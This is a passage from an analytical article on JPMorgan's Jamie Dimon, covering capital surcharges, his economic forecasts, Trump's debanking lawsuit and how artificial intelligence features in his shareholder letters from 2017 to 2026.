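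Dimon grants that a large bank's failure does more damage than a small one's. But he argues that large banks are less likely to fail, because having many businesses makes their income steadier, and that JPMorgan has become easier to wind up. He adds that taxpayers have never paid for failed banks' deposits, because the FDIC charges its losses to other banks.

The likelihood of failure does matter, and the surcharge formula mostly ignores it. But JPMorgan's record in 2008 is one case, and the government was supporting the whole financial system. The point about taxpayers leaves out the greatest harm from a banking crisis, which is lost output and jobs.

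Dimon's argument about the arithmetic is stronger. The American formula turns a bank's size, complexity and links to other institutions into a score, and every 100 points add half a percentage point to the surcharge. Most of the score comes from dollar amounts multiplied by fixed numbers, so inflation and economic growth push it up. Leaving aside the part that measures short-term funding, a bank with a score of 600 that kept pace with an economy growing 5 percent a year in dollar terms would reach about 977 after ten years, and its surcharge would rise from 3 to 5 percent.

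Dimon blames this effect for most of the increase in JPMorgan's surcharge, which was 3.5 percent in 2015. That seems fair, though the bank's assets grew by more than 80 percent over the decade, compared with about two-thirds for the economy in dollar terms. The Federal Reserve has accepted the criticism and proposed adjusting the formula every year for growth and inflation.

Together with the plans for the remaining Basel rules, the change would reduce required capital across the banking system by $20 billion to $21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 attempt to raise requirements, cast the Federal Reserve's only vote against the plans and called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". Dimon wanted larger reductions but also wanted the matter settled. At the start of December 2026,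 the Federal Reserve was preparing the final rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Three public forecasts

Dimon's warnings about markets and the economy get at least as much attention as his views on capital, but their record is weaker. On September 12, 2017, with Bitcoin at about $4,200, he told an investor conference that it was a fraud and would eventually blow up, though it might reach $20,000 first. It nearly did that December, and he looked right when it fell to about $3,200 a year later. But in October 2025 Bitcoin traded above $120,000, nearly thirty times its price when he spoke. Dimon said in 2018 that he regretted using the word "fraud", and his bank began letting clients buy Bitcoin in 2025, but he has remained a skeptic.

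On June 1, 2022, Dimon warned of an economic "hurricane", citing the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve's withdrawal of money from the markets. He did not know whether it would be a minor storm or a severe one. The S&P 500 fell by about 13 percent over the next four months, and rising interest rates brought down three sizable banks in 2023, including First Republic. But the wider economy held up. Unemployment stayed at or below 4 percent for almost two years, and output grew by nearly 3 percent in 2023. Dimon made a more precise forecast in October 2022, wrongly predicting that the United States would probably be in recession within six to nine months.

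In October 2025 Dimon told the BBC that he saw a raised risk of a serious fall in American share prices within six months to two years. He put the chance at about 30 percent and thought investors were assuming 10 percent. The period runs until October 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. A calm market until then would not disprove it, because he thought a fall was less likely than not. His warnings make more sense as a lender's precautions than as predictions, since a bank can fail if a downturn catches it unprepared but gives up only some profit if it prepares for one that never comes.

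### Presidents and the Trump lawsuit

Dimon has tried to stay on speaking terms with every administration. He donated mainly to Democrats until 2009, and Barack Obama praised his management of the bank that year, but by 2012 Dimon was calling himself "barely a Democrat". He joined a business advisory forum for Donald Trump in 2016 and supported the 2017 tax cut, but criticized Trump's policies on trade and immigration. In 2024 he endorsed no candidate, though The New York Times reported that he privately favored Kamala Harris.

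Dimon's influence on Trump was most visible on April 9, 2025, when he said on Fox Business that the president's new tariffs would probably lead to a recession. That afternoon, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days and said he had watched the interview. Trump also mentioned the sharp sell-off in government bonds, so Dimon was at most one influence among several.

Nine months later, on January 22, 2026, Trump sued JPMorgan and Dimon for at least $5 billion. He alleges that the bank closed his accounts and those of his businesses in 2021 for political reasons. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Sues JPMorgan for $5 Billion Over Debanking Claims* (2026) lists the claims against the bank as trade libel and breach of an implied duty of good faith. Trump accuses Dimon of breaking Florida's law on deceptive trade practices by putting him on a "blacklist". JPMorgan acknowledged in February that it had closed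 the accounts after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, according to the Associated Press' *JPMorgan concedes it closed Trump's accounts after Jan. 6 attack* (2026). It denies that its reasons were political.

Much of the early dispute was over which court should hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Says Trump Improperly Included Dimon in Lawsuit* (2026) reported the bank's argument that Trump had improperly named Dimon to sue in a Florida state court. JPMorgan wants the case heard in a federal court in New York, where its account agreements require customers to bring disputes. Trump's lawyers say those agreements don't cover the blacklist claim, while JPMorgan says it knows of no blacklist.

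The suit was still pending in September 2026. Anand and Stempel (2026), in *Capital One and JPMorgan bet that fighting Trump may be safer*, reported that legal experts thought the banks' defenses were strong, since customer agreements usually give a bank wide discretion to close accounts. Settling could also cost JPMorgan more than the payment to Trump. A federal regulator was examining about 100,000 complaints from customers of various banks who said they had lost their accounts unfairly, and a settlement could encourage many of them to sue.

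## Artificial intelligence in the annual letters, 2017 to 2026

In his letter for 2014, published in April 2015, Dimon warned shareholders that "Silicon Valley is coming." He meant startups that used large amounts of data to judge borrowers and could make a loan in minutes, while a bank might take weeks. One of them, Lending Club, had the largest stock market debut of any American technology company in 2014, as Business Insider India's *Jamie Dimon* (2015) noted.

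The new lenders turned out weaker than they looked. Lending Club bought a bank in 2021 and became a regulated lender. OnDeck Capital, which Chase had hired to approve small business loans in a day instead of a month, sold itself in 2020 for less than a tenth of what it was worth when it went public. Payments companies did better, and in his letter for 2025 Dimon counted Stripe and Block among the bank's most successful new competitors.

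The bank responded by building up its own data analysis. American Banker's *Key Tech Takeaways from Jamie Dimon's Annual Letter to Shareholders* quoted Dimon's boast in the letter for 2015, published in April 2016, that the bank's in-house capabilities were "as good as any in Silicon Valley". He was referring to a unit of 200 analysts and data scientists who looked for new business clients and tried to work out why customers left. He called this "big data", as he had a year earlier when describing how the bank scanned card payments for fraud. Within a few years he was crediting the same kind of work to machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, so some of the growth of AI in his letters is a change of vocabulary.

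### The first mention

In the letter for 2023, Dimon wrote that AI first appeared in "my 2017 letter to shareholders". He could have meant the letter for 2016, published in April 2017, or the letter for 2017, published in April 2018. In the letter for 2016, he mentioned machine learning twice in passing, once as a subject that other executives would cover and once in parentheses, as an example of what JPMorgan Chase had bought with the more than $9.5 billion it reported spending on technology.

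He almost certainly meant the letter for 2017. In a 30-word bullet point there, Dimon credited "artificial intelligence, big data and machine learning" with reducing fraud and improving service, lending decisions and marketing. He added, "And this is just the beginning." If machine learning counts as AI, the first mention was in the letter for 2016. By Dimon's own account, the bank had been using AI since early 2014 at the latest, years before either letter.

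### "All in", 2018 to 2022

AI first appeared in a heading in the letter for 2018, which JPMorgan Chase published in April 2019. The heading also mentioned cloud computing, and Dimon wrote of both that "we are all in". He had recently sent a senior team to China to study AI and financial technology, and found it hard not to be "both impressed and a little worried" by the progress there. He told a similar story in the letter for 2024, but dated the idea to about 2015. In that version, the team had not wanted to go, and came back with new ideas about digital banking and biometrics. He may have conflated two trips.

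The letter for 2018 has the most concrete account of what AI did for the bank. One program, DeepX, helped execute trades in 1,300 stocks a day. Other software predicted how much cash each ATM would need. Dimon expected machine learning for fraud detection to bring in about $150 million a year.

A fraud model learns from past payments known to be genuine or fraudulent, then gives each new payment a score. The bank declines payments that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest customers, so with the same model, a bank can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A better model should reduce both. Dimon claimed such an improvement, with a million more good customers approved and about a million more fraudsters declined, but he gave neither the period nor the totals.

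The $150 million was less than half a percent of the bank's net income that year, but it was large relative to fraud losses. Even in 2024, the consumer bank lost $500 million to fraud, including reimbursements to customers.

Dimon also admitted in the letter for 2018 that the bank had been slow to adopt the cloud, partly because he had dismissed it as another word for outsourcing. AI needs large amounts of computing power, which the cloud supplies on demand, so the delay had held back the bank's AI work too. That probably explains some of his urgency about AI. He still listed the delay among his mistakes six years later.

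AI gained little prominence in the next three letters. The letter for 2019, published in April 2020, was short and mostly about the pandemic. In the letter for 2020, published in April 2021, Dimon again discussed AI and the cloud together. In the letter for 2021, published in April 2022, he defended a plan to raise investment spending from $11.5 billion to $15 billion, which had alarmed investors.

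Dimon's letter for 2022 came out in April 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Khairi's *On all things Jamie Dimon* highlights its description of AI as "extraordinary and groundbreaking". Dimon counted more than 300 "use cases", the bank's term for individual tasks to which it applied AI, and some 1,500 data scientists and machine learning engineers. He also named ChatGPT as the kind of tool that might help employees.

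### First on the list, then off it

In his letter for 2023, Dimon put AI first among the issues facing the company, ahead of the First Republic purchase. He gave it about 600 words, twenty times the length of the bullet point six years before. He was convinced that its effects would be extraordinary and "possibly as transformational" as those of the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, computing and the internet. The bank now had more than 2,000 AI specialists and over 400 use cases, which Dimon said were already in production. Fortune (2024) reported only that the bank had "identified" them.

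The 400 uses were of machine learning and predictive AI in areas such as marketing, fraud and risk. The bank was still exploring generative AI, which produces text, code or images, for software engineering and customer service. So most of Dimon's evidence came from technology older than the generative AI that had made the field famous. The count is also a crude measure, because a tool for one small team counts as much as a model that screens every card payment.

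The new post of chief data and analytics officer was a better sign of commitment. Its holder sat on the Operating Committee, the bank's top management group, and reported directly to Dimon and to Daniel Pinto, then the bank's president. Dimon added that many AI projects "pay for themselves", but gave no figures. In October 2025 he told Bloomberg that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and saved about as much, which implies that AI was adding little to profit.

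Dimon's letter for 2024, published in April 2025, had no heading on AI. He gave most of the space to America's place in the world, domestic policy and lessons in management. He left AI largely to his executives, and *Marianne Lake, Letter to Shareholders* (Lake, 2025) listed it with technology and data among the consumer bank's priorities. The bank was still interested in AI, so a topic's prominence in the letter is a better guide to what Dimon wanted to argue that spring than to where the bank was spending money.

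### The claims in the letter for 2025

Dimon returned to AI in the letter for 2025, where it was the sixth of seven company issues. The main passage is again about 600 words long, but it is mostly about AI's effects on the world. For the bank's own projects, Dimon referred readers to the chief operating officer's letter. He also mentioned AI when discussing competitors, online shopping, inflation and cyberattacks, and he called the connections between the bank's employees a "neural network".

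He opens by claiming that AI adoption will probably be far faster than the adoption of electricity or the internet. This is well supported if adoption is measured by number of users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, while electricity took almost half a century from Edison's first power station to reach two-thirds of American homes. AI had the advantage of running on phones and networks that people already had.

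Changing how companies work is slow. The economist Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. Dimon seems aware of the problem. In his chapter on management he called for small teams that include AI specialists and work full time on one problem, because a project that takes up 1 percent of many people's jobs "will never get done". But he offered no evidence that companies in general will reorganize faster this time.

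He also expects AI to cure some cancers, reduce accidental deaths and eventually shorten the working week in the developed world. He was less careful in October 2023, when he told Bloomberg that the next generation would live to 100 without cancer and probably work three and a half days a week. None of these forecasts has a date, so they are hard to test.

The shorter week is the most doubtful prediction, because higher productivity does not automatically reduce working hours. The American factory week fell from about 60 hours in the 1890s to about 40 after the Second World War. Output per hour in American business has more than quadrupled since 1950, but people took the gains as income, and the factory week is still about 40 hours.

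Dimon's weakest claim is that investment in AI "is not a speculative bubble". He argues that the investment will bring significant benefits, but a technology can do that while its investors lose money. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, yet the internet still changed most industries. Dimon also wrote that he could not predict which companies would win, which implies that some investors are backing companies that will lose.

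Elsewhere in the letter he put the AI-driven spending of the five largest data center operators at $450 billion in 2025 and about $725 billion in 2026. If what they buy in 2026 lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, the five companies would need about $190 billion a year in extra cash, after running costs, to justify that one year's spending. They may earn that much, but Dimon did not try to show that they will.

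### Jobs, headcount and spending

Dimon has written about job losses with increasing certainty. In the letter for 2018 he said the bank was reviewing all its jobs to see which were most likely to disappear. In the letter for 2023 he wrote that AI "may reduce certain job categories". In the letter for 2025 he wrote that it "will definitely eliminate some jobs", though he also expected it to create many in cybersecurity, AI itself and fields that nobody can yet foresee. In all three letters he promised to retrain or redeploy the employees affected.

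The bank's figures show little sign so far of a break from past trends. The figures below come from the letters, except for 2025 headcount, which is the bank's year-end count, and 2025 technology spending, which is the budgeted amount.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $99.1 billion | $185.6 billion |
| Employees | 243,000 | 318,500 |
| Revenue per employee | $408,000 | $583,000 |
| Technology spending | $9.5 billion | About $18 billion |
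| Technology spending as a share of revenue | About 10 percent | About 10 percent |

Revenue per employee rose by 43 percent over nine years, but consumer prices rose by about a third, so the real gain was well under 10 percent. Higher interest rates and the purchase of First Republic account for some of that gain. Technology spending almost doubled but only kept pace with revenue. The bank planned to spend nearly $20 billion on technology in 2026.

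The bank added more than 60,000 people in five years, yet its headcount barely grew in 2025, a year of record revenue. AI may have helped limit hiring, but Dimon had also been pressing managers to become 10 percent more efficient. In a talk reprinted in the letter for 2024, he asked managers with 100 people whether they could get by with 100 or fewer. He presented this as ordinary business discipline, which could have slowed hiring without AI.

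Dimon himself raises the main objection to his optimism. He wrote that workers had time to adjust and retrain in earlier transformations, but that AI may spread faster than they can move into new jobs. If AI arrives faster than electricity did, as he claims, then it is less reassuring that workers eventually adapted to electricity.

Dimon's remedies for job losses from AI are retraining, income assistance, early retirement, help with relocation and changes to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low-income workers. He was already calling for a larger credit in the letter for 2017, before he saw AI as a serious threat to jobs. A larger credit would help someone who loses a good job and takes a poorly paid one, but the credit pays nothing to people without earnings. In 2025 a single worker without children could get at most $649, and nothing with an income above about $19,000.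 Congress would have to change the credit fundamentally for it to cushion displaced office workers.

The evidence on retraining is mixed. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, found that some American programs that prepare people for a particular industry raised earnings substantially, but those programs were small and screened their applicants. At Davos in January 2026, Dimon went beyond the remedies in his letter's AI passage and said he would accept government limits on mass layoffs if society needed them.

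### Incidents, cyberattacks and the bank's interests

Dimon described the new risks from AI, including deepfakes, misinformation and weaknesses in computer security, as "manageable if companies, regulators and governments prepare". He wrote that things will go wrong, and warned that governments could overreact to the first serious incident and regulate useful innovation out of existence, or underreact and learn nothing from it. He also considers the bank rules written after 2008 an overreaction.

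This is sensible advice for accidents that a company or a country can survive. JPMorgan, for example, absorbed the London Whale loss and tightened its controls. But the advice depends on the first serious AI incident being survivable too. If it could do irreparable damage, most of the work has to be done beforehand, which makes "prepare" the important word in Dimon's sentence. He did not say what preparation would involve or who should pay for it.

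Cyberattacks are the AI risk the bank knows best. In the letter for 2018, Dimon called them perhaps the biggest threat to the American financial system and reported that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year and employed more than 3,000 people to defend against them. In the letter for 2023, he wrote that criminals were using AI to break into companies' systems and that the bank was using it to stop them. In the letter for 2025, he said AI would "almost surely" make the risk worse.

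Dimon published that letter on April 6, 2026. The next day Anthropic announced that JPMorgan was among about a dozen organizations using its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic held the model back from general release because the same ability would help attackers. JPMorgan therefore got an early chance to repair its systems, while smaller banks outside the group did not.

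JPMorgan buys AI software and also helps finance the AI industry. In 2025 it arranged billions of dollars in loans for a data center in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Its Security and Resiliency Initiative is a ten-year plan to finance $1.5 trillion of activity in industries important to national security, including AI and the power supply for data centers. The plan includes up to $10 billion of initial direct investment. The bank also offers important clients advice from its own AI experts.

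JPMorgan lends to the AI industry, so Dimon has an obvious reason to deny that there is a bubble, though he may still be right. His warning about jobs deserves more trust because it invites the kind of regulation he usually opposes.
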